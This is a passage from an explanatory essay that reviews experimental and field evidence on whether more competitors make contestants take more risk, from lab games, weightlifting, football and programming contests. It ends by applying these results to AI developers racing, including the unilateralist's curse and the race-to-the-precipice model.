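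The theory predicts a much smaller interaction. In equilibrium, six more players should add 13 boxes in the lottery contest and 16 in the all-pay auction, a difference of 3. These predictions fit the all-pay auction results well and the lottery results badly. The theory also predicts that pairs should take about 20 more boxes in the all-pay auction than in the lottery, but they took only one more.

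The number of rivals may have made so little difference in the lottery contest because choosing the wrong number of boxes lowers a player's average payoff only slightly. Against one rival who takes 36 boxes, the best reply is about 24, but a player who also takes 36 loses only about 17 units per round on average. Against seven rivals who each take 35, the best reply is about 39, and increasing from 35 to 39 gains less than one unit.

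Caution reduces a player's chance of winning much more in the all-pay auction, especially when there are many rivals. Suppose every rival takes 35 boxes. Taking 36 boxes instead of 35 raises a player's chance of winning from 50% to 70% against one rival, and from 12.5% to 64% against seven. A player who takes a single box wins about a third of the time against one rival, because that rival may find the red chip, but almost never against seven, because all of them would have to find it.

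Contestants' choices varied less across treatments than the theory predicts, with averages ranging from 35 to 51 boxes instead of from 25 to 61. Andersson and colleagues describe similar inertia in a two-player experiment by Nieken (2010), in which about half the choices after 27 rounds were still not the high-variance option that theory predicts. Risk aversion could explain why Spadoni and Potters' players took fewer boxes than predicted in three of the treatments, because it gives the penalty more weight relative to the prize. It can't explain why pairs in the lottery took 11 more than predicted, and those players did not describe themselves as any more willing to take risks than the others did.

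The average of 51 boxes in the largest all-pay auctions is also ambiguous, because it is very close to 50, the choice that gives the most green chips on average. Players who only wanted to collect many chips would have chosen about 50, whereas choosing the predicted 61 meant accepting a lower average for a better chance of coming first. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that more rivals lead people to take more risk, but weaker evidence that people will sacrifice average performance to do so.

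Spadoni and Potters also consider tacit collusion. If everyone takes few boxes, somebody still wins the prize and the group pays fewer penalties, so people who meet repeatedly might learn to take fewer. In both versions of the all-pay auction, players took more risk in the last three rounds, when they had little future cooperation to lose. Pairs probably find it easier to cooperate than groups of eight, which would exaggerate the effect of the number of competitors. But players who can't see one another's choices would struggle to notice when someone stopped cooperating.

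### When gambling is always a mistake

Players in the large all-pay auction were at least right, in theory, to take more risk. In the contest in *No guts, no glory* (Eriksen and Kvaløy, 2015), players should in theory take no risk, regardless of the field size, but they still took more when they had more rivals.

Eriksen and Kvaløy had 192 students at the University of Stavanger in Norway play 15 rounds of a betting game in fixed groups of two or four. Each player began a round with 100 units and could bet any part of them on a lottery with a one-in-five chance of paying four times the bet. Whoever finished with the most units won a cash prize, and the others got nothing.

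The bet resembles the researcher's long shot, which is worth taking only when more than five people compete. If all four players bet nothing, each wins 25% of the time, and a player who switches to betting wins only 20% of the time. Betting nothing is an even better choice if the others bet, because it wins whenever all their bets fail, which happens 80% of the time against one rival and 51% against three. The best choice therefore doesn't depend on what rivals do or on a player's attitude to risk.

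In two of the three treatments with four players, everyone also learned the winner's total after each round. In one of those two, the lottery paid ten times the bet instead of four times.

| Treatment | People | Average bet | Share of bets at zero | Share of bets at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two players, winner's total hidden | 40 | 17.8 | 63% | 6% |
| Four players, winner's total hidden | 40 | 36.7 | 28% | 12% |
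| Four players, winner's total shown | 56 | 50.5 | 20% | 30% |
| Four players, winner's total shown, tenfold lottery | 56 | 52.1 | 18% | 25% |

Players in groups of four bet about twice as much as players in pairs when the winner's total was hidden. When Eriksen and Kvaløy showed the total and the lottery paid four times the bet, only 7% of players bet nothing in the first round, but about a third bet nothing by the last round.

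The difference between pairs and groups of four mostly developed during the experiment. In the first round, pairs bet 31 on average and groups of four bet 40, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Pairs then learned to bet less. Their average bet fell from 24 in the first five rounds to 15 in the last five, and their share of zero bets rose from 51% to 72%. Over the same period, the average in groups of four barely changed, from 38 to 36. Facing more rivals may not have made people much bolder at the start, but it may have made it harder for them to learn that betting more was a mistake.

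Players can learn more easily from experience in a pair that betting nothing improves their chances. A player who bets nothing against someone who keeps betting wins four rounds in five, but only about half the rounds in a group of four. Losing may also encourage people to bet. Eriksen and Kvaløy found that players bet less after winning a round, and only a quarter of players win each round in a group of four, compared with half in a pair. When they adjusted for past wins, gender and whether a player had ever bet nothing, the estimated gap in bets between pairs and fours fell from 49 units to 28. (These estimates exceed the gap in actual bets because the method accounts for bets being limited to between 0 and 100.) However, cautious players win more often in this contest, so past wins are partly a result of betting less, and the adjustment doesn't show how much of the gap comes from losing.

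The prize also differed, at 100 Norwegian kroner in groups of four and 50 in pairs, which kept average earnings at 25 kroner per person per round. This makes it harder to attribute the whole difference to the number of rivals, but the smaller prize doesn't explain why pairs learned faster. A player who bet nothing while everyone else gambled would earn 40 kroner a round on average in a pair and 51 in a group of four, so the financial reward for learning was greater in the larger groups.

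The statistical tests treat each person as independent, even though the 80 people in these two treatments formed only 30 groups. This probably matters less here than where players saw the winner's total and could influence one another directly.

### Copying the winner

In groups of four, the average bet rose from 36.7 to 50.5 when players saw the winner's total, although seeing when someone had won without betting might have helped them learn. Players bet more after a round in which the winner had a high total. They also became more likely to bet nothing after seeing a winner with exactly 100 units, so copying winners could lead them to either a good or a bad strategy.

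Winners are a misleading sample because players never see the failed bets. If all four players bet, at least one bet succeeds in 59% of rounds, although each bet fails 80% of the time.

Imitation is another possible reason why players might take more risk in larger fields. When more players bet, at least one is more likely to succeed, and the winning total tends to be higher. People who copied the winner would then take more risk in a larger field without thinking about their own chances. Eriksen and Kvaløy varied the feedback only in groups of four, so their results can't show whether imitation becomes stronger as the field grows.

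Imitation doesn't explain the main results on field size, though. When Eriksen and Kvaløy compared pairs with groups of four, players could not see the winner's total, and Spadoni and Potters' players did not learn one another's choices. In real contests, where people hear a lot about winners, imitation could add to any effect the number of rivals has by itself.

Eriksen and Kvaløy suggest that people follow a rule of thumb that winning requires risk. They draw on the availability heuristic, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's term for judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. Stories about success tend to feature people who took risks. Most players seem to have been trying to win the contest with the wrong idea about how to do it, rather than misunderstanding the task and trying to collect as many units as they could. Players who wanted the most units should have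 bet much more when the lottery paid ten times the bet, because each unit they bet then returned two on average instead of 0.8, but the average bet was almost the same.

### People who gamble without a rival

Unlike these two experiments, Embrey and colleagues' test of Seel and Strack's model of when to stop also had people do the task alone. Its contests always had two people, so it provides no direct evidence on the effect of field size, but it shows how much people gamble even without rivals.

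The 240 participants were students in Maastricht. Each watched a value that began at 15 and moved up or down by one every quarter of a second, and a downward move was always more likely. They could stop at any point within 90 seconds, and the participant who stopped at the higher value won €1.50. In the solo version, a participant's chance of winning the same prize was her final value divided by 30. Stopping immediately gave her a 50% chance, and waiting could only lower it.

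The table shows what happened in the last five rounds of each version. "Gambled" means that the participant did not stop immediately.

| Chance of an upward move | Predicted value, contest | Average value, contest | Average value, alone | Gambled, contest | Gambled, alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 49.6% | 14.5 | 14.7 | 14.2 | 96% | 95% |
| 47% | 13.7 | 12.9 | 12.7 | 82% | 79% |
| 33.8% | 14.5 | 14.7 | 14.4 | 26% | 36% |

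In the contest, people gambled, and they lost most when the value declined at a moderate rate, as Seel and Strack predicted. But people behaved almost the same way with no rival, when they should all have stopped at 15. Without the solo version, most of this behaviour would have been wrongly attributed to competition.

When the decline was moderate, final values in the contest showed the predicted pattern of frequent small gains and occasional large losses, which did not appear when people played alone. After adjusting for experience, Embrey and colleagues found that people were less inclined to gamble against a rival than alone when the decline was steepest. They suggest that contest incentives can crowd out an existing taste for gambling.

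With a moderate decline, participants were more likely to stop immediately if their previous opponent had finished on 15, and less likely if that opponent had finished higher. The best reply to someone who stops immediately is to gamble, so participants seem to have been copying their opponents rather than working out how to beat them.

If people enjoy gambling or dislike doing nothing, they will take more risk than predicted in any contest. This may be why Spadoni and Potters' pairs took too many boxes in the lottery and why Eriksen and Kvaløy's pairs bet at all. Comparing small and large contests removes this problem if the taste for gambling is equally strong in both, but it may not be if larger contests are more exciting.

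The evidence on excitement is limited. In *The Opposing Processes Model of Competition*, Hangen, Elliot and Jamieson assigned 115 people to either compete or not compete while doing a card task that measures risk-taking. Those who competed showed more physiological arousal but did not take more risk overall, so arousal doesn't necessarily lead to more risk-taking. However, the study compared competing with not competing, and having many rivals might have a different effect.

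Filippin and Gioia (2017), in *Competition and Subsequent Risk-Taking Behaviour*, found that men took less risk after losing a tournament than after receiving the same low payoff at random. They attribute this to men's reaction to losing, perhaps because of emotion or a feeling that results are outside their control. Since a larger field has more losers, such a reaction would tend to reduce risk-taking there. Spadoni and Potters found little support for this idea, as winning or losing the previous round had no clear effect on how many boxes players took. Players who had just found the red chip, however, took about two more boxes.

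### Pairs, students and small prizes

Both experiments on field size compare two-person contests with larger ones. People may treat a contest against one opponent differently from a contest against several, and under the one-half rule the best choice changes when a third contestant is added. Comparing two contestants with eight therefore can't separate the effect of having more than one rival from the effect of adding further rivals.

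Spadoni and Potters' equilibrium figures for other field sizes suggest how to separate them. In the all-pay auction, the predicted average is 45 boxes with two players, 51 with three, 61 with eight and 62.5 with ten. The third player accounts for more than a third of the increase between two and eight. An experiment of similar size might well detect the predicted ten-box increase from three players to eight, but researchers would need a far larger sample to detect the 1.5-box increase from eight to ten.

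Students may also respond differently from people who compete for a living. Embrey and colleagues cite an experiment on investment choices by Kirchler, Lindner and Weitzel (2018), in which tournament prizes led both students and finance professionals to take more risk, while rank incentives did so only among the professionals. Experiments with students could therefore understate risk-taking in professions where people care a lot about rankings. (In that task, riskier choices also had higher average returns, so taking more risk wasn't necessarily a mistake.)

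The prizes were modest. Eriksen and Kvaløy's players earned 375 kroner on average over the 15 rounds, and participants in Maastricht earned about €17. The size of the prize does not change the best strategy in either contest, so higher stakes would mainly give people a reason to think harder. They might then gamble less, as the pairs in Stavanger did with practice.

The small losses in these experiments are a bigger limitation. Spadoni and Potters' players risked a penalty worth a twentieth of the prize, and a failed bet in Stavanger affected only that round. A researcher whose risky project fails may lose her job, which could outweigh the appeal of gambling against many rivals. The losses also fell only on the people who took the risks. Embrey and colleagues left out a third person who would bear the losses, as a fund's investors do, because concern for that person might have changed contestants'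 behavior.

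## Field evidence from sport, funds and innovation contests

Professional athletes and fund managers know their contests well and have far more at stake than students in a laboratory. However, most field studies measure how being behind or having close rivals affects risk-taking, and few provide much evidence on the effect of the number of rivals.

### Announcing a weight in advance

Weightlifters publicly announce the weight they will try to lift before each attempt, so researchers can observe the risk an athlete intends to take, whereas most sports show them only the results. Genakos and Pagliero (2012), in *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments*, studied the Olympic Games and the World and European Championships from 1990 to 2006. Their data cover 3,763 athletes, counting anyone who changed body-weight category as a new athlete. Each athlete has three attempts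 at the snatch, which lifts the bar overhead in one movement, and three at the clean and jerk, which pauses at the shoulders. The final score is the sum of the athlete's best successful lift of each type, and the top three win medals. During the competition, a board shows everyone's attempts and results so far.

A lifter who announces a heavier weight takes a larger gamble, because the lift adds more to the score if it succeeds but is more likely to fail. Researchers can observe this choice separately from the result of the lift. With only the final scores, they couldn't tell whether an athlete had failed at an ambitious weight or an easy one.

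Genakos and Pagliero estimate that each extra kilogram lowers the chance of a successful lift by about 1.2 percentage points. Suppose an athlete with no successful lift yet has a 57% chance of lifting 125 kg, for an average of 71.3 kg. Announcing 126 kg would lower the chance to 55.8% and the average to 70.3 kg, so the heavier weight is both riskier and worse on average. But many athletes already have a successful lift. For someone with 120 kg secured, announcing 125 kg would add 2.9 kg to the score on average, and announcing 126 kg would add 3.3 kg. The heavier announcement is still riskier for this athlete, but it might also be a sensible way to score more. The box experiment by Spadoni and Potters has the same ambiguity, because taking more boxes raised the average up to a point.

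### Position, closeness and number in weightlifting

Athletes just behind the leaders take the most risk. Genakos and Pagliero compared each athlete's attempts within a single championship. Athletes announced 0.4 kg more when second than when first, 0.7 kg more when fourth and 0.9 kg more when sixth. The difference then shrank, and below seventeenth place it was no longer statistically significant. Between neighbouring places, the announced weight rose most from first to second and from third to fourth. The incentive to gamble should also change most at these points, because a leader cannot move up and an athlete in fourth place is just outside the medals.

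An athlete's rank depends partly on how earlier lifts went, which can distort this comparison. Genakos and Pagliero therefore also made instrumented estimates based on changes between attempts, using earlier results to predict changes in rank. In these estimates, an athlete in sixth place announces at least 1.8 kg more than the leader, which is half the average increase between attempts. The effect falls to zero between eleventh and fifteenth place.

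The measure of closeness was the share of competitors whose scores were within 10 kg of each athlete's. This share is usually about a quarter. In roughly a tenth of cases it is more than half, and athletes took more risk in those cases. They also announced 1.2 kg more than usual when the rival immediately above was close and the rival immediately below was far away, and 1.2 kg less when it was the other way round.

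The number of competitors had a much smaller effect. With ten more competitors, the announced weight was 0.08 kg higher in the estimate that Genakos and Pagliero highlight, and 0.04 to 0.07 kg higher in two others. The table lists these results alongside the effects on performance.

| Comparison | Announced weight | Chance of lifting a given weight |
|---|---|---|
| Sixth place instead of first | At least 1.8 kg heavier | At least 10 points higher |
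| More than half the field within 10 kg | Heavier | 14 points lower |
| Ten more competitors | 0.04 to 0.08 kg heavier | 4 to 7 points lower |

Genakos and Pagliero conclude that risk-taking increases in more intense competitions, where intensity refers to the share of the field that is close rather than the number of rivals. The estimate for the number of rivals is about a ninth of the difference between first and sixth place in the same regression. Its margin of error runs from roughly 0.02 to 0.14 kg, so even the upper end is tiny if that comparison is fair.

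### Why the effect of field size might look small

The comparison may not be entirely fair, because the regression holds an athlete's interim rank fixed. If an athlete is sixth in a field of thirty instead of twenty, the ten extra competitors all rank below sixth. They are unlikely to affect who wins the medals, so the athlete has little reason to respond to them.

If the extra competitors came from the same range of ability as the current field, some of them would be ahead, and the athlete in sixth place might drop to ninth. The estimates for rank suggest that this wouldn't lead to much more gambling either. Athletes in the first five places announce on average 0.5 kg more than they would in the lead, compared with 0.66 kg for the first ten places and 0.64 kg for the first thirteen. A larger field has more athletes behind the leader, but those at the bottom don't take especially large risks,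 much as followers in some research races give up when the gap is too wide.

The theory also predicts little change in fields of this size. Suppose that results follow a bell curve and three athletes win medals. An average athlete who doubles the standard deviation of her results raises her chance of a medal by about 15 percentage points in a field of twenty and about 16 in a field of thirty. The large changes the theory predicts come when the field grows from two contestants to three or four, and the championships offer little evidence about contests that small.

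The regression also takes the previous announcement as given, so it measures only what athletes add after their first attempt and would miss any tendency to choose a heavier first weight in a large field. The additions can accumulate, so ten more competitors might raise the third attempt by about 0.16 kg instead of 0.08 kg, which is still very little.

The number of entrants in a championship doesn't vary at random either. More prestigious events may attract more entrants, and athletes announce heavier weights at those events. When Genakos and Pagliero compared athletes only within the same championship and year, the estimated effect of ten more competitors fell to 0.04 kg and was no longer statistically significant. They couldn't estimate the effect in their strictest comparison, which follows one athlete through one championship, because the number of competitors stays the same throughout.

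### More failures without more risk

Field size is more clearly associated with performance. At the same weight and interim rank, an athlete's chance of success is 4 to 7 percentage points lower with ten more competitors. Athletes announce slightly heavier weights in larger fields, but this would explain only about 0.1 percentage points of the drop.

Almost all of the extra failed lifts in larger fields happened at weights that the athletes would have chosen anyway. A researcher who had only the results might mistake these failures for greater risk-taking. This is a serious problem for studies that infer risk-taking from crashes, bankruptcies or variable results, because performance under pressure may also get worse as the field grows.

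Genakos and Pagliero suggest that pressure explains why athletes do worse near the top of the rankings and in close contests. An earlier version of their study, *Risk taking and performance in multistage tournaments* (2009), reports that an athlete is over 30% less likely to lift the announced weight when ranked first than when ranked tenth. The lower success rate in large fields might also be due to pressure, or to weaker motivation, which is how psychologists explain the N-effect.

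The estimate for field size is less reliable than the one for rank because it comes from the simpler regressions, which don't correct for how an athlete's rank and announcement depend on the results of earlier attempts. That correction at least halved the estimated effect of rank on success. However, the drop in the success rate was about as large when comparing within the same championship and year, so prestige alone doesn't explain it.

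### The rivals just above and just below

*Reference Points, Risk-Taking Behavior, and Competitive Outcomes in Sequential Settings* (Nishihata and Otani, 2024) uses a much larger dataset from official bench-press competitions. Its main estimates use 246,521 observations of amateur lifters, who receive no prize money. Each lifter has three attempts and is ranked by the heaviest successful one. After each attempt, the lifter has about a minute to declare the next weight. At that point the rival ranked just below has already declared, but the lifter must guess what the rival just above will try.

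Nishihata and Otani measure pressure from below as the lower rival's declared weight minus the lifter's own best lift so far that day. Pressure from above is the higher rival's predicted attempt minus that same best lift. They estimate how each kind of pressure changes the weight a lifter attempts, relative to the lifter's personal best.

| An extra 10 kg of pressure from | Second attempt | Third attempt |
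|---|---|---|
| The rival just above | 4.5 kg heavier | 4.1 kg heavier |
| The rival just below | 1.1 kg heavier | 0.6 kg heavier |

On this measure, pressure from above is greater when the higher rival is further ahead. The result therefore shows that lifters attempt heavier weights when they are further behind, which is an effect of position rather than closeness. It also fits a simple strategy of trying to lift more than the rival, since overtaking a stronger rival requires a heavier lift. For each 10 kg of pressure from above, men added 4.6 kg to their second attempt and women added 2.6 kg.

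Lifters were more successful when defending a place than when trying to gain one. On the third attempt, a lifter who would be overtaken if they failed was 3.3 percentage points more likely to succeed, while one who could overtake the rival above was 3.8 points less likely. Simulations by Nishihata and Otani suggest that without pressure from rivals, many lifters would choose lighter weights and still succeed less often, although some would do better.

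The timing of declarations is meant to ensure that rivals aren't responding to how strong the lifter looks that day. But the pressure measure also subtracts the lifter's own best lift, which depends on the lifter's form. A lifter who failed an ambitious first attempt would score higher on this measure and might also be someone who tends to attempt heavy weights.

Nishihata and Otani look only at the rivals ranked directly above and below each lifter, because most lifters keep their place or move by one between attempts. Their main regressions do not include the number of competitors. But some competitions in the data have as few as two people, so researchers could use the data to test whether lifters behave differently in categories of two, three and ten.

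### Football teams that are behind

Teams in European football often play two matches against the same opponent, one at each team's ground, and the team with more goals over both matches goes through. Mueller-Langer and Andreoli-Versbach (2013), in *Leading-effect vs. Risk-taking in Dynamic Tournaments*, studied 573 of these pairings between 1955 and 2009. A random draw decided which team played at home first. Home teams won 53% of the first matches and lost 21%, so the draw affected which team was likely to be behind before the second match.

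A team that is behind after the first match gains little from playing for a draw in the second. If it takes more risks, second matches should have fewer draws and more goals, since an attacking team is more likely both to score and to concede. Mueller-Langer and Andreoli-Versbach found no difference between first and second matches in the proportions of home wins, draws and away wins. The average number of goals rose from 2.48 to 2.70, a statistically significant increase, but they considered one extra goal in about five matches too small to matter.

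They also tested whether the second match had more goals when the first had produced a larger lead, and found that it did not. The team that played its second match at home won 51.8% of the pairings, which is statistically indistinguishable from half.

Mueller-Langer and Andreoli-Versbach interpret these results as a sign that both teams take the same risks whatever the score. That would make sense if the leader copied its opponent to protect its lead, as in Cabral's research race. But goals are an indirect measure of risk. If the team that is behind attacks more while the leader defends more, the total number of goals might hardly change. Teams may also wait until the last few minutes to take risks, which would have little effect on the average for a whole match.

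Grund and Gürtler (2005) found that teams in the German football league that were behind in a match were more likely to replace a defensive player with an attacking one, though the change didn't improve their results. A substitution shows what the coach intended, much as an announced weight shows what a weightlifter intended. The football evidence therefore doesn't rule out gambling by teams that are behind, but it gives reason to doubt that such gambling has much effect on who wins. It can't show how the number of rivals affects risk, because every pairing has two teams.

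### Fund managers and racing drivers

Investors tend to move their money to funds that have outperformed others, so fund managers compete for rank. Genakos and Pagliero cite studies by Brown, Harlow and Starks (1996) and by Chevalier and Ellison (1997), which found that mutual funds with poor results by the middle of the year became more volatile. This evidence is again about the effect of being behind, and it infers risk-taking from funds' results rather than from announced intentions. A struggling fund's volatility could rise even if the manager did nothing, because the prices of the shares it owns may have become more erratic.

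The number of rivals a fund faces is also hard to define. A manager might be competing with every fund that investors can buy, with funds that hold similar shares, or with colleagues at the same company who want the same promotion. These groups can differ in size by a factor of a hundred. A researcher who counts the wrong group could find no effect of field size even if managers respond strongly to the rivals they watch.

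Competitors are easier to identify in motor racing. Boudreau and colleagues, whose work on software contests is described below, cite a study by Bothner, Kang and Stuart (2007) of how NASCAR drivers' risk-taking depends on their ranking and position. They point out that the study doesn't use random variation in competition. Drivers with many close rivals may differ from the others in skill, equipment or experience, any of which could affect how they drive.

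### Who enters a large contest

Organisers often decide how many people to admit after considering how hard the task is, which also makes it difficult to compare large contests with small ones. Boudreau and colleagues give several examples of contests with open entry. In 1418 the builders of Florence's cathedral invited anyone to propose a way of constructing its dome, a problem architects had failed to solve for fifty years, and chose a design by Filippo Brunelleschi, a goldsmith and clockmaker. The Netflix Prize of 2006, for a better way of recommending films, attracted 5,169 individuals and teams. If organisers invite more people when nobody knows which approach will work, large contests will have more unusual entries and more failures even if the number of rivals doesn't affect anyone's choices.

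Contestants also choose which contests to enter. Since a risky method does better against more rivals, researchers who always use one would prefer a large contest, and those who always use a reliable method might avoid it. The larger contest would then have more risk-taking even though nobody had changed their method.

To avoid both problems, researchers need fields that differ in size for reasons unrelated to the task or the contestants.

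### Software contests with accidental differences in size

Boudreau and colleagues found such differences on TopCoder, a website where programmers compete to solve problems. Hundreds of people may enter an event, and the site divides them into virtual rooms of no more than twenty. Everyone in a division gets the same three problems and 75 minutes to solve them, but people compete mainly against others in their room, where rank determines any cash prizes. TopCoder chose small rooms partly because it thought hundreds of direct rivals would discourage people.

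The rooms differ in size largely by accident. The number of entrants rarely divides evenly into groups of twenty, and some people register but don't turn up. These no-shows decide not to compete before they know the problems or their opponents, and the remaining contestants never see their names. Boudreau and colleagues could therefore compare contestants who worked on the same problem at the same time in rooms of different sizes. They covered 645 problems and adjusted for the contestants' skill ratings.

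In one of their first estimates, each additional competitor lowered the average score in a room by about 5 points. The average was 283, so going from fifteen competitors to twenty would lower it by about 9%. Weightlifters also have a lower success rate in larger fields, although they have much more at stake.

Scores fell throughout the distribution as rooms grew, and higher scores fell by more points than lower ones. If contestants had responded to extra rivals by taking more risks, scores would probably have spread out instead. This is only mild evidence against an increase in risk-taking, because a failed solution scores zero and cannot score any lower. On one difficult problem about basketball strategy, only 47 of the 338 people who opened it produced a solution that passed the tests.

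With more entrants, the best score in each room fell less than the other scores, as one would expect from the extra attempts alone. If scores followed a bell curve and nobody changed their behaviour, the best of twenty scores would on average be 0.13 standard deviations higher than the best of fifteen. The best score rose with the number of entrants on uncertain problems, which were those that combined several areas of knowledge.

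The accidental variation in the number of competitors is also narrow. In 99% of cases, a room had between fifteen and twenty competitors, so if all were equally likely to win, each one's chance ranged only from 6.7% to 5%. Even if contestants followed the theory exactly, their incentive to gamble would hardly change over that range. A test of the theory would be more informative if some rooms had two or three competitors.

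TopCoder contests include a gamble that researchers could measure directly. After the programming phase, contestants have 15 minutes to examine their rivals' code and try to make it fail. A successful challenge earns 50 points and wipes out the rival's score for that problem, while an unsuccessful one loses 25 points. A challenge raises a contestant's score on average if its chance of success is more than one in three. A contestant who makes challenges with lower odds accepts an average loss for the possibility of overtaking others. Boudreau and colleagues treated challenges as a possible distortion and checked their results using the scores from before this phase. Researchers could test whether contestants gamble more in rooms with more competitors by counting each contestant's low-odds challenges and adjusting for the amount of code available to attack.

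## Whether more AI developers make an extreme gamble more likely

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are competing to build the most capable AI systems. One worry is that a developer will take an extreme gamble, such as releasing a powerful system without adequate testing, that could harm people everywhere. Adding developers could make this more likely even if each of them behaves exactly as before. If each of n developers gambles independently with probability p, the chance that at least one does is

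1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

When p is 5%, the chance is 14% with three developers, 26% with six and 46% with twelve. The table compares these figures with those under other assumptions about how developers behave.

| Each developer's chance of gambling | 3 developers | 6 developers | 12 developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, independent | 14% | 26% | 46% |
| Rises with n (5%, 7%, 10%), independent | 14% | 35% | 72% |
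| Falls as 1/n (5%, 2.5%, 1.25%), independent | 14% | 14% | 14% |
| 5%, correlated | 9% | 10% | 10% |

In the second row, there are more developers and each is more likely to gamble. Both changes contribute to the increase, as they did to the extreme results in the fair-gamble equilibrium. Each developer's chance of gambling might instead fall if new developers split the same money and talent into smaller shares, so that fewer had enough to run a dangerous project. If that chance fell faster than 1/n, adding developers would make it less likely that any of them gambled.

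The last row assumes that conditions that tempt developers to gamble arise 10% of the time, and that each developer then gambles half the time. The chance of at least one gamble can't exceed 10%, however many developers there are. But when those conditions arise, an average of six out of twelve developers gamble, which is worse than a single gamble if the harms add up. AI developers use similar methods and read the same research, so their decisions are probably somewhat correlated.

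A gamble need not end in disaster. If developers act independently, each gambles 5% of the time, and one gamble in ten causes a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is 1.5% with three developers and 5.8% with twelve.

### Good intentions and bad judgement

A larger group can be more dangerous even if its members aren't competing. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers people who all want what is best for everyone, and who can each take some action without the others' agreement. If each relies on their own judgement, someone will act more often than is best for the group, because it takes only one person who overestimates the benefits. Effective Altruism Concepts' *Unilateralist's curse* gives the introduction of rabbits to Australia as an example.

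Suppose that releasing a certain AI system would do more harm than good, with a net value of −1, and that each developer's estimate of this value follows a bell curve centered on −1 with a standard deviation of 1. Each developer then has a 16% chance of wrongly thinking that release would be beneficial. The chance that at least one developer makes this mistake is 40% with three developers, 65% with six and 87% with twelve.

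*Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) begins with a similar problem at auctions, where the winner may have paid too much because everyone else thought the item was worth less. Bidders can allow for this by bidding less, and developers could require a stronger case for release when there are more of them. If each of the twelve developers released the system only when its estimate of the system's value was above 1.2, the chance of a harmful release would fall from 87% to about 15%. A system with a true value of +1 would still almost certainly be released, since only one of the twelve would need an estimate above 1.2.

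Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, which discourages people from acting alone. The critical essay *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* notes that they concede the historical record doesn't clearly support it.

The curse can occur even if no developer becomes more reckless as the group grows. It depends on developers making independent mistakes, so it is weaker if they all rely on the same evidence and tend to be wrong together. Competition could worsen it by giving developers an incentive to believe their systems are safe enough to release.

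### Long shots and skipped precautions

A developer that spends its whole training budget on an unproven design is taking a long shot. If the design fails, the developer and its investors lose money, and customers use another company's system. The earlier results about tournaments apply fairly directly to this choice if the prizes are unequal enough and the other premises hold.

Skipping safety tests to save time is more like skipping the fire precaution in the earlier example, since it doesn't necessarily make a developer's performance more variable. Anyone arguing that more rivals encourage it must therefore also assume that skipping tests helps a developer win, and that the developer's expected loss from a disaster shrinks relative to this benefit as the number of developers grows.

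Suppose developers' results follow a bell curve and skipping the tests raises a developer's average result by a tenth of a standard deviation. The developer's chance of winning then rises by 2.8 percentage points in a field of two and 2.9 in a field of three, but only 1.6 in a field of ten. If a disaster would cost the developer a fixed amount, such as a fine, skipping the tests is therefore least tempting in the field of ten.

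But suppose that a developer loses only the prize in a disaster, and that disasters happen to one in ten winners that skipped the tests. Skipping them then lowers a developer's chance of winning and keeping the prize from 50% to 47.5% in a field of two, and from 33.3% to 32.6% in a field of three. In a field of ten, it raises this chance from 10% to 10.5%, because a developer that is less likely to win has less to lose from a disaster.

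Each developer also has less reason to be careful when a disaster would hit everyone, because its precautions make no difference if another developer causes the disaster. If each of the other developers has an independent 5% chance of causing one, the chance that they all avoid it is 90% when there are three developers in total, but only 57% when there are twelve.

A long shot can also be dangerous when it succeeds. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, treats training a stronger model with unknown properties as dangerous in itself. An unproven design that worked unexpectedly well might produce such a model, so more long shots could affect safety even if no developer skipped any tests.

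### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of how developers might sacrifice safety to win. Each of n teams has a capability, c, that is equally likely to be anything from 0 to μ, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s builds the first AI, which works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

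A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards its rivals. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A large μ means that capability usually decides the race, and a small μ means that a team can gain a lot by cutting safety.

Suppose first that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. All the teams then choose the same level of safety, and each wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, whatever the number of teams. Winning in place of a rival is worth se, so the expected gain is εse/μ. The cost is an additional probability ε of disaster if the team wins, which comes to ε/n. These are equal when

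s = μ/(en),

and if this is more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. Adding teams reduces safety because each team wins less often, so it expects to lose less by making its own AI more dangerous.

The teams in this model trade safety for speed. Cutting safety raises a team's score by a definite amount, so teams do not choose how variable their performance is. The danger is therefore unrelated to the appeal of long shots, even though both can increase with the number of rivals.

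Armstrong and colleagues also consider teams that know their own capability but not their rivals'. A team with capability c in a field of n then chooses a safety level s = c/(en − e + 1), capped at 1. If everyone's capability is public, the most capable team wins and chooses s = Δ/e, also capped at 1, where Δ is its lead over the second team. At this level of safety, the second team would not gain by cutting its own safety enough to overtake.

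The table gives the chance of disaster according to their formulas when enmity is 0.5.

| Teams | μ = 1, nobody's capability known | μ = 1, own known | μ = 1, all known | μ = 5, nobody's capability known | μ = 5, own known | μ = 5, all known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% | 0% | 3.0% | 10% |
| 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% | 0% | 1.3% | 22% |
| 10 | 80% | 83% | 82% | 0% | 17% | 38% |

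More teams usually mean more danger, except when capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own. With μ at 5, the chance of disaster falls from 3.0% to 1.3% as the field grows from two teams to five. It falls because only the less capable teams take risks, and they are less likely to win in a larger field. No team becomes more careful, and some take more risk. For example, a team with a capability of 2 chooses complete safety against one rival, but a safety level of 0.67 against four.

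This benefit disappears as more teams join. With ten teams, the team with a capability of 2 lowers its safety to 0.36, more capable teams start to take risks too, and the chance of disaster rises to 17%. The formula implies that, for any μ and any positive level of enmity, the chance of disaster approaches 100% as the number of teams grows.

When every team's capability is public, how careful the leader is depends on its lead over the second team, and the number of teams matters only because it affects that lead. With μ at 5, the lead averages 1.7 when there are two teams and 0.45 when there are ten. If eight much weaker teams joined two strong ones, the leader would have the same lead and be just as careful.

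In this model, only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, so extra teams don't create more opportunities for one. The at-least-one calculation therefore doesn't apply, and every change in the table comes from how safely the teams behave and which of them wins.

### Newer models that add developers

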